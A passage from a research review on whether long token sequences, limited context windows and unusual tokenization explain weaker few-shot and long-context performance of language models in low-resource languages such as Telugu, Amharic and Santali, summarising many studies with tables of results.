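The Telugu results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long prompts are the main problem. Telugu had a token premium of 8.44 on GPT‑3.5's tokenizer, so six problems that take about 400 tokens in English would take more than 3,000 in Telugu. GPT‑3.5 still solved more than twice as many Telugu questions with the Telugu demonstrations. The extra length may still have reduced accuracy, but by less than using demonstrations in the same language as the questions raised it.

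Tu and colleagues did not include a zero-shot prompt, so their results can't show how much any of these demonstrations helped compared with none. Answer format is a problem here too. On XL-WiC, a yes-or-no task where guessing would score about 50%, Llama 3.1 scored 29.7% in Persian with English demonstrations and 62.3% with Persian ones. A score that far below 50% suggests many of its replies were in a form the software couldn't read.

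Even irrelevant text in other languages could help. Tu and colleagues placed an unrelated sentence before each English demonstration. When these sentences were in several languages instead of English, scores rose in 16 of 18 comparisons, nine of them statistically significant. Llama 3.1's score on XCOPA rose from 55.5% to 64.7%. The added sentences contain nothing about the task, so perhaps they help by preparing the model to process text that isn't English.

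Even with demonstrations in the same language as the questions, Llama 3.1 averaged only 71.6% on XCOPA in the low-resource languages, compared with 90.8% in the high-resource ones. Machine-translating the low-resource questions into English and using English demonstrations raised its average to 76.7%, and raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 67.7% to 80.5%. This suggests that the models had trouble understanding the original questions, though translation also shortens the prompt. On the maths problems, translation raised Qwen2.5's score by three points but lowered Llama's from 68.5% to 60.0%, possibly because of translation errors.

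### Languages in rare scripts

Demonstrations may help little if the model barely knows the language. In *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) tested three models with two to seven billion weights on sorting sentences into seven topics in 20 languages. Five of the languages use rare scripts: Santali, N'Ko, Tamasheq, Dzongkha and Tigrinya. DeepSeek 7B scored 83% in English without demonstrations. In all five rare-script languages it scored below 25%, the score it would get by always choosing the most common topic.

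Li and colleagues compared three kinds of help. Labelled demonstrations were sentences in the language with their topics. Translations were either an English meaning for each word of the question or similar sentences with their English versions, but without topics. Fine-tuning adjusted a small set of weights using the full training set. The order below is for Llama 3.2 3B, and they report the same trend for the other two models.

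| Languages, by zero-shot accuracy | Most effective | Next | Least effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20%, language and script almost unknown to the model | Translations | Labelled demonstrations | Fine-tuning |
| Below 45%, but better known | Fine-tuning | Translations | Labelled demonstrations |
| Above 45%, such as Kazakh, Urdu and Basque | Fine-tuning | Labelled demonstrations | Translations |

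Labelled demonstrations thus worked better than translations only in languages the model already handled fairly well. In the weakest languages, with zero-shot scores below 30%, one similar sentence with its English translation raised accuracy by more than 22 points on average, and by 36 points for Santali on Llama 3.2. The model probably didn't learn much Santali from one sentence. The English version of a similar sentence can reveal the topic by itself, and randomly chosen sentences often lowered accuracy.

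Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. With one labelled N'Ko demonstration and its translation, moving the instructions from before the demonstration to after it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 30% to 42%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of more examples was linked to sequence length. They tried prompts with one to five translated sentences and counted a language as benefiting if at least three of the four longer prompts did better than the one-sentence prompt. Languages with higher token premiums were significantly less likely to benefit, as we'd expect if long sequences made examples less useful. But the models also tend to be least proficient in the languages with the highest premiums, and the test didn't control for that.

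Some of the fine-tuning results partly separate the effect of tokenization from that of the model's familiarity with a language. DeepSeek's tokenizer split Tigrinya, Santali and N'Ko almost entirely into single bytes, but the model predicted Tigrinya text better than the other two, and fine-tuning helped more in Tigrinya. Dzongkha and Tigrinya were about equally unfamiliar to Llama 3.2, but Dzongkha had fewer tokens per byte, and fine-tuning helped more in Dzongkha. Both familiarity and tokenization therefore seem to matter, though each comparison involves only two or three languages.

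### Hundreds of demonstrations

Current models can take far more demonstrations than the handful used in these tests. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, gave four models up to 1,000 translated sentence pairs for each of ten very low-resource languages. The table gives chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash translating from English with randomly chosen examples. chrF++ measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's characters and words match those of a human translation.

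| Language | No examples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight (Morocco) | 2.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Oro (Nigeria) | 13.6 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Emakhuwa (Mozambique) | 26.8 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 36.0 |
| Efik (Nigeria) | 31.3 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 |
| Ladin (Italy) | 38.9 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 60.8 |

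Gemini's Tamazight score jumps after one example almost entirely because the model switches from Latin letters to the Tifinagh script, which the reference translations use. Lu and colleagues inspected the output and found that without examples, Gemini wrote valid Tamazight but earned almost no credit because it used Latin letters.

The gains in Oro are more like learning a language. A native speaker rated Gemini's translations of one sentence out of 100, giving 0 to those made with one and ten examples and 60 to the one made with 250. The one-example translation appears to be in Igbo, a Nigerian language with many more speakers. This is only one sentence, but it shows that a rising chrF++ score doesn't always mean a usable translation.

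Tamazight is also a useful test of the effect of length. Translating the test set with 250 examples in each prompt cost $2 to $3 for typical languages written in Latin letters and up to $12 for Tamazight in the Tifinagh script. Since the price depends on the number of tokens, the Tamazight prompts were probably several times as long. Yet Tamazight gained 11.0 points between one example and 1,000, a larger gain than in seven of the other nine languages. This shows that a strong model can keep learning from examples in a script with very long token sequences, though one language can't refute the correlation that Li and colleagues found.

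The choice of examples also mattered. Fifty examples whose English sides shared words with the sentence to be translated worked as well as 250 random ones. For Oro, 1,000 Bible verses gave a score of 25.3, compared with 42.9 for 1,000 random sentences from the same source as the test. Gains this large therefore depend on having examples similar to the text being translated, and few low-resource languages have many of them.

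Other studies found that the benefit levelled off sooner. *A Komi-Yazva--Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) compared zero, four and eight examples for Komi-Yazva, a language of Russia with very few speakers, and nearly all systems improved most with the first four. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, with seven and eight billion weights, on Javanese and Sundanese. Scores rose by about four points on average and mostly levelled off at 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, which is probably at least a few hundred sentence pairs. Example instructions and answers in Javanese or Sundanese, with no translations, helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of sentence pairs, so a good part of the gain may come simply from seeing more of the language.

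### Four Slavic languages

If gains depended mainly on the language, different models should gain in the same languages. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this with seven models and four Slavic languages. The models sorted the same 204 short texts in each language into seven topics. The few-shot prompt had one demonstration for each topic.

The table shows the gain from demonstrations in percentage points. The last column is from a test on Ukrainian court decisions in Ovcharov's *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026).

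| Model | Average of the four languages | Czech | Polish | Russian | Ukrainian | Ukrainian court decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | +10.5 | +9.3 | +15.7 | +8.8 | +8.3 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | +6.2 | +7.8 | +5.9 | +7.4 | +3.9 | −6.6 |
| Nova Pro | +3.5 | +1.5 | +5.1 | +3.0 | +4.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | +3.2 | +2.9 | +3.4 | +1.5 | +4.9 | −26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.7 | +5.0 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +3.4 | +0.4 |
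| Mistral Large 3 | −0.4 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +2.9 | −4.4 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −8.4 | −3.8 | −6.3 | −15.7 | −7.8 | −6.2 |

For five of the seven models, demonstrations changed scores in the same direction in all four languages. Average gains ranged over 19 points between models, but only from 1.1 to 3.7 points between languages. Of the 28 results, one for each model in each language, 12 were statistically significant, including all those for Nemotron and Maverick. Ovcharov concludes that the effect of demonstrations depends on the model, not the language.

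This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also depends on the task. Nemotron gained 8.3 points on topics and lost 12.8 on court decisions, both in Ukrainian. Ovcharov's earlier paper attributed the losses on court decisions to Ukrainian-language demonstrations as such. The topic results contradict this, since five of the seven models gained from Ukrainian demonstrations on that task.

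Maverick is the best evidence that the model itself matters, because it also lost 4.2 points on a Ukrainian grammar test. With demonstrations, it assigned too many texts to politics and to science and technology, and the share of Russian geography texts it classified correctly fell from 70.6% to 23.5%. The agreement between languages may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the seven demonstrations were also the same in every language, as the parallel design suggests, one unlucky choice of demonstrations could have lowered the scores in all four.

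The four languages are also too similar for the conclusion to cover Amharic or Telugu. Averaged over six tokenizers, fertility is 2.25 in Polish, 2.28 in Czech and 2.66 in Ukrainian, or about 1.8 to 2.2 times that of English. Somide's equivalent figure for Amharic on GPT‑5's tokenizer is 7.36. Telugu's fertility can be much closer to that of the Slavic languages on a modern tokenizer, but Telugu belongs to an unrelated family and has its own script.

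All four languages also have plenty of training text. Ukrainian has the least, with 196 gigabytes in one large web collection. By comparison, Swahili, which is not one of the four, has about 2.4 gigabytes in the collection that AfroBench used. Language could well have an effect only where text is much scarcer or token sequences are much longer. The topic benchmark covers 205 languages, so the same experiment could be extended to test this.

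The Ukrainian results offer a small test of sequence length, because the models' tokenizers differ. Qwen3 32B uses 3.62 tokens per Ukrainian word and gained 3.9 points from demonstrations, while Maverick uses 2.16 and lost 7.8 points. The models differ in many other ways, but Qwen3 benefited from demonstrations even though they took more tokens.

### Learning from the prompt and knowing the language

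*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn an unfamiliar language from the prompt. The researchers had models translate Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China, and then repeated the test with its letters replaced using a fixed cipher, so that *amban* became *encep*. The cipher made any Manchu the models had seen in training of little use, so they had to rely on the prompt. Scores fell only a little, except for DeepSeek‑V3, which had presumably learned more Manchu in training. Most of the models were therefore learning mainly from the prompt.

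One model can also gain more from examples in its prompt than another and still translate worse. In the Efik tests by Lu and colleagues, 250 well-chosen examples raised the score of Gemma 3 27B from 19.8 to 29.3 and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 31.3 to 35.4. Gemma gained more than twice as much, but its Efik was so weak at the start that even with 250 examples it scored below Gemini with none. Fine-tuning Gemma on 1,012 sentence pairs and then adding the examples raised its score only to 30.1.

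Weak knowledge of the language therefore explains these results better than a general failure to learn from prompts. Even in the rare-script languages, labelled demonstrations raised scores above the zero-shot level, though generally by less than translations did. Weak knowledge may also explain this smaller gain, because a model that can't identify the topic of a Santali sentence will have difficulty learning from a label such as "sports". Santali's very long token sequences could add to the difficulty.

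## Experiments on context windows and input length

Long token sequences can hurt few-shot prompting by leaving no room for the demonstrations. In 2023, ChatGPT could process 4,096 tokens at once, counting both the prompt and the reply, and one news article in Telugu could take up most of that space.

### When no demonstration fits

That year, Petrov and colleagues pointed out that less text fits in a model's context window in languages with longer token sequences. Ahia and colleagues studied how this affects few-shot scores in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* They tested two models in 22 languages, with instructions in English and anywhere from no demonstrations to as many as would fit, so the maximum number of demonstrations differed between languages.

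The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking claims against evidence, finding an answer in a passage, summarising news articles in their own language, and summarising articles from other languages in English. The two models were ChatGPT and BLOOMZ, an open model trained on 46 human languages. BLOOMZ can in principle take inputs of any length, but the free online service the team used to run it accepted only 1,000 tokens.

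In the same-language summarisation task, most of the Telugu and Amharic articles left no room in ChatGPT's context window for even one demonstration, so Ahia and colleagues could test these languages only zero-shot. In most languages where demonstrations fit, even one raised ChatGPT's scores, and adding more raised them further. They concluded that tokenization makes ChatGPT much less useful to speakers of languages like Telugu.

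The team had no few-shot scores for Telugu or Amharic summaries, so they inferred this loss. They wrote only that they "suspect" these languages would have gained as the others did. The later Telugu maths results from Tu and colleagues give this some support. But gains from demonstrations vary widely between tasks and models, so gains in other languages are a poor guide to how much Amharic lost.

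Demonstrations did not improve BLOOMZ's scores on any task, and sometimes a single one lowered them sharply. The model tended to copy passages from the demonstration into its answer. Ahia and colleagues suggest that its training suited it to zero-shot prompts, and in most cases its zero-shot scores were higher than ChatGPT's few-shot ones. Losing the room for demonstrations therefore did not hurt BLOOMZ's performance. The 1,000-token limit still affected it, because some articles were too long even without demonstrations and the team had to shorten them. Summaries of the shortened articles scored lower, though these articles were also longer to begin with, which may have made them harder to summarise.

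### Cost, scores and national development

Ahia and colleagues also checked whether languages that cost more to process had lower scores. OpenAI charges by the token, so cost here largely reflects sequence length. The researchers compared both cost and scores with the Human Development Index (HDI) of the main country where each language is spoken. The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person.

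The table gives two correlations for each pair. The first, Spearman's, uses only the rank order of the languages, and the second, Pearson's, measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Task | Cost and score | HDI and cost | HDI and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | −0.61, −0.55 | −0.41, −0.60 | +0.34, +0.38 |
| Summaries in the same language | −0.23, +0.21 | −0.42, −0.43 | −0.44, −0.57 |
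| Summaries in English | +0.27, −0.17 | −0.41, −0.45 | −0.18, +0.24 |

Only the first task shows the expected pattern, with clearly lower scores in languages that cost more to process. For both kinds of summary, the correlation is positive or negative depending on which measure of correlation one uses, so there is no clear relationship. The scores may also not be comparable across languages, since Ahia and colleagues say elsewhere that they are interested in changes within each language, not comparisons between languages.

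The statistical tests are also hard to interpret. With 22 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, yet the paper marks even −0.17 as significant. The team probably counted each language more than once, perhaps with different numbers of demonstrations, which would make chance patterns look more reliable than they are.

The link between cost and development is more consistent, with languages of less developed countries costing more to process on all three tasks. Ahia and colleagues describe a "doubled unfairness", in which people who can least afford the service pay more for worse results. Their figures support the claim of worse results for checking claims but not for same-language summaries, where scores were higher in the languages of less developed countries. The higher costs also can't show that long sequences lower scores,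 because less developed countries probably have less text online, which could also lower scores.

### How many demonstrations fit

The number of demonstrations that fit in a prompt is

(window − instructions − question − answer) ÷ length of one demonstration, rounded down.

Suppose the task is to summarise a news article. In English, the instructions take 100 tokens, the article takes 600, and each demonstration takes 700. The user also reserves 150 tokens for the summary. ChatGPT's old window of 4,096 tokens has room for four demonstrations, since (4,096 − 100 − 600 − 150) ÷ 700 ≈ 4.6.

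Suppose that everything except the English instructions takes five times as many tokens, which is about what Ahia and colleagues found for languages such as Telugu and Georgian. The article then takes 3,000 tokens, the summary 750 and each demonstration 3,500. The calculation becomes (4,096 − 100 − 3,000 − 750) ÷ 3,500 = 0.07, so no demonstration fits. Here are the results for other windows and an intermediate language.

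| Context window, in tokens | English | Language with twice the tokens | Language with five times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | article and summary don't fit | article and summary don't fit |
| 4,096 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 128,000 | 181 | 90 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,427 | 713 | 284 |

In a small window, the number of demonstrations falls faster than the token premium rises, because the question and answer take up more of the space too. Doubling the tokens reduces the number from four to one, and above a premium of about 2.75 none fit. In a large window, the question and answer take up little of the space, so about a fifth as many demonstrations fit in a language that needs five times the tokens.

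### What larger windows change

Context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens in early versions of GPT‑3 and Llama to as many as a million by 2025, according to *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026). Newer tokenizers also leave more room for demonstrations. At Telugu's premium of 1.96 on GPT‑4o's tokenizer, a 128,000-token window fits 92 of the Telugu demonstrations in this example. Lack of room, the problem Ahia and colleagues identified in 2023, therefore can't explain low few-shot scores on short tasks in current models.

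The limit still matters when each demonstration is a long document. If a report takes 10,000 tokens in English and its summary takes 150, a window of 128,000 tokens has room for 11 demonstrations in English but only one in a language that needs five times as many tokens. A million-token window has room for 18 in that language, though the user still pays for every token. The limit could also matter for translation, where Lu and colleagues found gains from hundreds of examples, but several hundred sentence pairs usually fit because they are short.

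### Finding a sentence in a long text

Even when a prompt fits in the context window, a longer token sequence could make the model use it less well. Most multilingual tests of this hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it, a task known as "needle in a haystack".

Agrawal, Dang and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment in *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning*. They took BBC news articles in English, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Swahili and Somali, and hid sentences in them that gave a "magic number" for a city. All five languages use Latin letters, which removes the largest differences in tokenization. The prompts ranged from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens.

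Scores fell in all five languages as the prompts grew. The best models, Gemini 1.5 and GPT‑4o, found the number about 96% of the time in English but about 36% in Somali. When they had to find three numbers and name the largest, their accuracy was 40% in English and 0% in Somali.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute part of the difference to tokenization, because models that used fewer tokens per word did better. But those models, Gemini 1.5 and GPT‑4o, were also among the strongest in other ways. Vietnamese is a counterexample within the study. Two of the six models, Claude 3 and a long-context version of Llama 2, used more tokens per word in Vietnamese than in Somali (2.89 against 2.47 for Claude 3), yet Vietnamese scores averaged over all six models were much higher. The token difference is probably even larger for equal content, because written Vietnamese puts a space after every syllable,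 which makes its words very short.

The team also filled each prompt to a set number of tokens, so a language with more tokens per word had less news text in its prompt rather than a longer prompt. Any effect of tokenization in this study would therefore have to come from how the words were split, not from input length.

### Equal token counts in 26 languages

The broadest test of this kind is ONERULER, a benchmark from *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025). It hides numbers in novels in 26 languages, with instructions translated by native speakers. The prompts are about 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens long. In the main comparison, prompts at each length had the same number of tokens for every model and language.

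Low-resource languages did worse even when prompts had the same number of tokens, so longer inputs can't be the only cause of the gap. Average accuracy in the five languages with the smallest Wikipedias was 11 points lower than in the five with the largest at 8,000 tokens, and 34 points lower at 128,000. The gap would probably be larger if the prompts had equal content, since a Tamil prompt holds less text to search than an English one with the same number of tokens.

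Length may still play a part, since the widening gap suggests that extra tokens hurt performance more in languages the model handles less well. In ordinary use, a model could therefore do worse on a Tamil document both because it has more tokens and because each extra token does more harm. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap widens because developers use little text from low-resource languages when they train models to handle long inputs, but they didn't test this explanation.

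One of Kim and colleagues' Tamil documents took 42,124 tokens on Gemini's tokenizer and 103,990 on Qwen's. They therefore repeated the tests with the same text for every model, using the tokenizer of GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 to set the amount of text in each language. A Tamil text of 128,000 tokens on that tokenizer took 33,249 on OpenAI's newer one.

High-resource languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script still did better than the others, and the gap widened with length. Korean, Hindi and Chinese were near the bottom, even though their texts often had the fewest tokens. These languages did worse than English despite having shorter sequences, which is good evidence against length as the main cause.

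However, this second comparison matched content across models but not across languages. With the older tokenizer, a fixed number of tokens holds much less content in Tamil than in English. Kim and colleagues therefore did not measure the gap for the same document in two languages.

Training data alone also doesn't explain some of the results. On the two longest settings, Polish had the highest average accuracy, at 88%. English came sixth with 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. Differences between the novels could partly explain this. For example, English prompts used *Little Women*, while the Korean novel has only about 12,000 tokens on OpenAI's newer tokenizer, so one copy can't have filled the longest prompts.

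The wording and language of the instructions strongly affected accuracy at a fixed length. Telling the models that they could answer "none" if the number was absent reduced accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens, mainly because they answered "none" when the number was there. With Korean text of the same length, replacing Korean instructions with English ones raised average accuracy from 61% to 78%. The text to search was still in Korean, so the way the models handled the instructions must have caused part of the original low score.

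### Reasoning over long multilingual inputs

Hengle and colleagues built MLRBench to test reasoning about a text, which is harder than finding a number in one. It uses short stories about people moving objects between places, with questions such as where the football was before the garden. The same stories and questions appear in English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. The researchers spread the relevant sentences through up to 128,000 tokens of other text and ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

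This study reports both zero-shot and few-shot scores, unlike the haystack tests above. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over the seven languages.

| Input length, in tokens | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 51.3 | 52.1 | +0.8 |
| 2,000 | 40.6 | 46.8 | +6.2 |
| 4,000 | 40.5 | 43.3 | +2.8 |
| 8,000 | 36.6 | 40.8 | +4.2 |
| 16,000 | 35.7 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
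| 32,000 | 32.5 | 34.8 | +2.3 |
| 64,000 | 31.1 | 33.3 | +2.2 |
| 128,000 | 31.7 | 33.4 | +1.7 |

Longer inputs reduced accuracy, and much of the loss came with the first few thousand tokens. Demonstrations still helped at every length, though they helped less at 32,000 tokens and above.

Few-shot accuracy differs between languages even at the same input length. On the simplest factual questions, accuracy in English fell from 69% at 16,000 tokens to 62% at 128,000, while accuracy in Hindi fell from 37% to 30%. Hindi was therefore 32 points behind English at both lengths. Accuracy in Arabic fell much more, from 40% to 18%.

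Hengle and colleagues report that accuracy fell more steeply in languages further from English, as measured with lang2vec. Seven languages are too few to separate the effect of structural distance from the effects of script or the amount of training text. The tests on Llama 3.1 8B are also weak evidence about stronger models, since that model answered only about half the questions correctly even with no added text.

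### Longer inputs with the same task

English-only experiments avoid the differences between languages. Researchers take questions that a model can already answer, add text that doesn't change the answers, and measure how far the score falls.

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) used true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. One prompt might state that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie, then ask whether Samantha is younger than Julian. The researchers wrote each fact into a paragraph and added other text to make prompts of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

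Across five models, including GPT‑4, average accuracy fell from 92% on short prompts to 68% on long ones. Guessing gives 50%, so by the correction used earlier, the models answered an estimated 84% of the short prompts and 36% of the long ones correctly without guessing. These estimates are approximate because the researchers counted replies with no answer as wrong, and such replies became more common as the prompts got longer.

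The drop in accuracy was already clear beyond 500 tokens, a small fraction of what these models could accept. Irrelevant text was only part of the cause, because accuracy also fell when Levy and colleagues lengthened the prompt only by repeating the two relevant paragraphs. GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 lost less accuracy with this repetition than with irrelevant text.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of distraction more completely. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%, so finding the information was not the main difficulty.

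The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell by at least 7% at 30,000 tokens on every task. In a stricter version, they hid the filler from the model, so it could use only the problem and the question, which stayed as far apart in the sequence as before. The table shows each model's accuracy with no gap and the change in percentage points with hidden gaps of two sizes.

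| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | 3,750 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, no gap | 3,750 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

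Distance alone can evidently hurt these small models. Du and colleagues link this to a bias in training towards certain positions in the input. They found a partial remedy in having the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Larger commercial models mostly lost less. With 7,500 blank spaces, GPT‑4o lost 7.0 points on maths, 2.1 on exam questions and nothing on the other two tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 7.7 points on maths but lost 11.0 on programming. Claude's figures are hard to use. Two of its four tasks have identical figures, which looks like a copying error, and its accuracy on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to give readable answers.

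*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that newer models also do worse on hard maths problems when the prompt contains extra material, including long irrelevant text. Scores fell by 12% for Qwen3.5 27B, 15% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9% for both gpt‑oss‑120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. The models also used up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems. The extra text may therefore lower scores partly by making a model stop reasoning too early, which would matter most on problems that need long reasoning.

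### How ordinary few-shot prompts compare

Most few-shot prompts are much shorter than the inputs in these tests. A typical text in the topic test Ovcharov used has 15 to 30 words, so seven demonstrations and a question take about 150 to 300 tokens in English, excluding instructions and labels. At 3.1 tokens per word, the average for Greek and Maltese, they take about 370 to 740. At Amharic's premium of 5.91, they would take about 870 to 1,740.

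Maths prompts can be longer. The earlier example of six Telugu problems takes about 3,400 tokens on GPT‑3.5's tokenizer and about 800 on GPT‑4o's. Most of these lengths are within the range where Levy and colleagues found that performance fell, but below the shortest gap that Du and colleagues tested and far below ONERULER's minimum of 8,000 tokens.

The results allow a rough estimate of how much the extra length could lower accuracy. In the tests by Levy and colleagues, accuracy fell by an average of nearly seven points each time the prompt doubled in length. In the few-shot results from Hengle and colleagues, it fell by a little over two points per doubling between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens. If a high token premium lowered accuracy as much as added text does, these rates would give the following losses.

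| Language | Token premium on GPT‑4o's tokenizer | Estimated loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 1.62 | 2 to 5 |
| Telugu | 1.96 | 2 to 6 |
| Amharic | 5.91 | 6 to 17 |

Even the higher estimate for Wolof is far below the 21 to 44 point gaps between Wolof and English in *MMLU-ProX*. For Amharic, length could account for a substantial part of the gap, at least in models as sensitive to length as those from early 2024.

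These estimates are probably too high for strong recent models on short tasks, because added text can distract a model, whereas a high tokenization premium only spreads the same content over more tokens. GPT‑4o lost only 2.1 points on exam questions with 7,500 blank spaces added, far more extra tokens than a few short Amharic demonstrations would add.

Padding an English prompt also leaves its words intact, so the English-only experiments don't measure the harm a tokenizer can do by splitting words in bad places. These estimates could therefore miss some of the harm from a high premium.

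## Experiments that cut the same text into different tokens

A high token premium breaks the text itself into more pieces, which padding does not do. Researchers can imitate this in a trained model because its vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same string. For example, a tokenizer may encode "cat" as one token, but the model also accepts "c" and "at", or three single letters. The wording, language and model weights stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the tokens.

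### Cutting English into smaller pieces

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models with seven or eight billion weights on 20 English benchmarks. They presented each question in its ordinary tokens, in randomly chosen smaller tokens, and in single characters. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* that Llama 3's tokenizer averages about 4.86 characters of English per token, so splitting a prompt into single characters makes it nearly five times as long. Amharic's premium on GPT‑4o's tokenizer, 5.91, is not much higher.

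The table shows how much of their ordinary score the models kept on average, and their scores on MMLU, all in per cent.

| Model | Score kept, random smaller tokens | Score kept, single characters | MMLU, ordinary tokens | MMLU, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 | 71.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 44.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 30.4 |

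Models that scored higher with ordinary tokens lost less, and splitting the text into smaller pieces generally lowered scores more. The percentages somewhat overstate how much performance the models kept, because they include correct guesses. After the earlier correction for guessing, Llama's MMLU score is 58% with ordinary tokens and 26% with single characters, so it kept about 44% of its score, not 65%, while Qwen kept 84%.

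Even so, Qwen lost only seven points on MMLU when the text became nearly five times as long, and length may not have caused all of that loss. Single characters are also unfamiliar to models, which train almost entirely on ordinary tokens. Llama could repeat a word correctly from unusual tokens 92% of the time, but when Zheng and colleagues asked it which of two words contained a misspelling, it could barely tell a real misspelling from a correct word in unusual tokens.

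Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, did much worse. They tended to continue character-by-character text with near-gibberish such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models imitate the apparent misspellings in the prompt, while chat models have learned to reply fluently whatever the question looks like. Many few-shot tests use base models, so the results for chat models may understate the effect of tokenization on those tests.

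Where a tokenizer cuts text can affect accuracy even when the number of tokens stays the same. Llama's tokenizer cuts a ten-digit number into groups of three from the left, as 849, 207, 991, 3. When such numbers were cut from the right instead, as 8, 492, 079, 913, they still had four tokens, but Llama's accuracy on addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. On another task, matching computer code to a description, splitting the input into single characters raised accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9%, even though it made the input longer.

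These results may not carry over to languages that are rare in a model's training data. Common English words appear in that data so often, and in so many forms, that the model can recognise them from their letters. Tigrinya appears far less often, so the model may be unable to reconstruct a Tigrinya word from unfamiliar pieces.

### The same test in 27 languages

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six tasks. With random cuts, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its average score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. With the text split into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%. Llama's losses are about twice those Zheng and colleagues found in English, though the tasks differ.

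To separate length from unfamiliar cuts, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test, a multiple-choice science exam, with alternative cuts that changed the number of tokens by no more than 5%. They conclude that most of the loss remained. The averages for Qwen3 over 24 languages suggest a smaller share:

| How the text is cut | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 78.3 |
| Different tokens, up to 5% more of them | 75.5 |
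| Random tokens of any length | 71.8 |
| Single characters | 66.0 |

When the text was cut into different tokens but their number stayed close to the ordinary count, Qwen3 lost 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 with random tokens. The 3.7-point difference could be due to length, but it could also be due to unfamiliarity, since a cut of nearly the ordinary length probably keeps more of the ordinary tokens. The loss at nearly equal length was 0.1 points in English, 6.8 in Nepali and 7.8 in Hungarian, so unusual cuts do more harm in some languages than in others.

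Splitting text into single characters changes little for Qwen3 in the languages with the longest sequences, because its tokenizer already cuts Telugu, Gujarati and several other languages almost that finely. Gemma 3's tokenizer uses longer tokens for them. Across seven of these languages, splitting the text into single characters lowered Gemma's average on the science exam from 53.9% to 40.9%, but Qwen's only from 47.8% to 43.6%. Gemma did better than Qwen in all seven languages with ordinary tokens, but worse in six of them with single characters.

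Qwen presumably does better because it was trained on nearly the same sequences. If so, lengthening English text provides weaker evidence about low-resource languages than it first seems to. The long Telugu sequences a model processes in ordinary use are at least similar to those it was trained on. Those sequences may have made the training itself less effective, but experiments on finished models can't show that.

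### Adding tokens without further training

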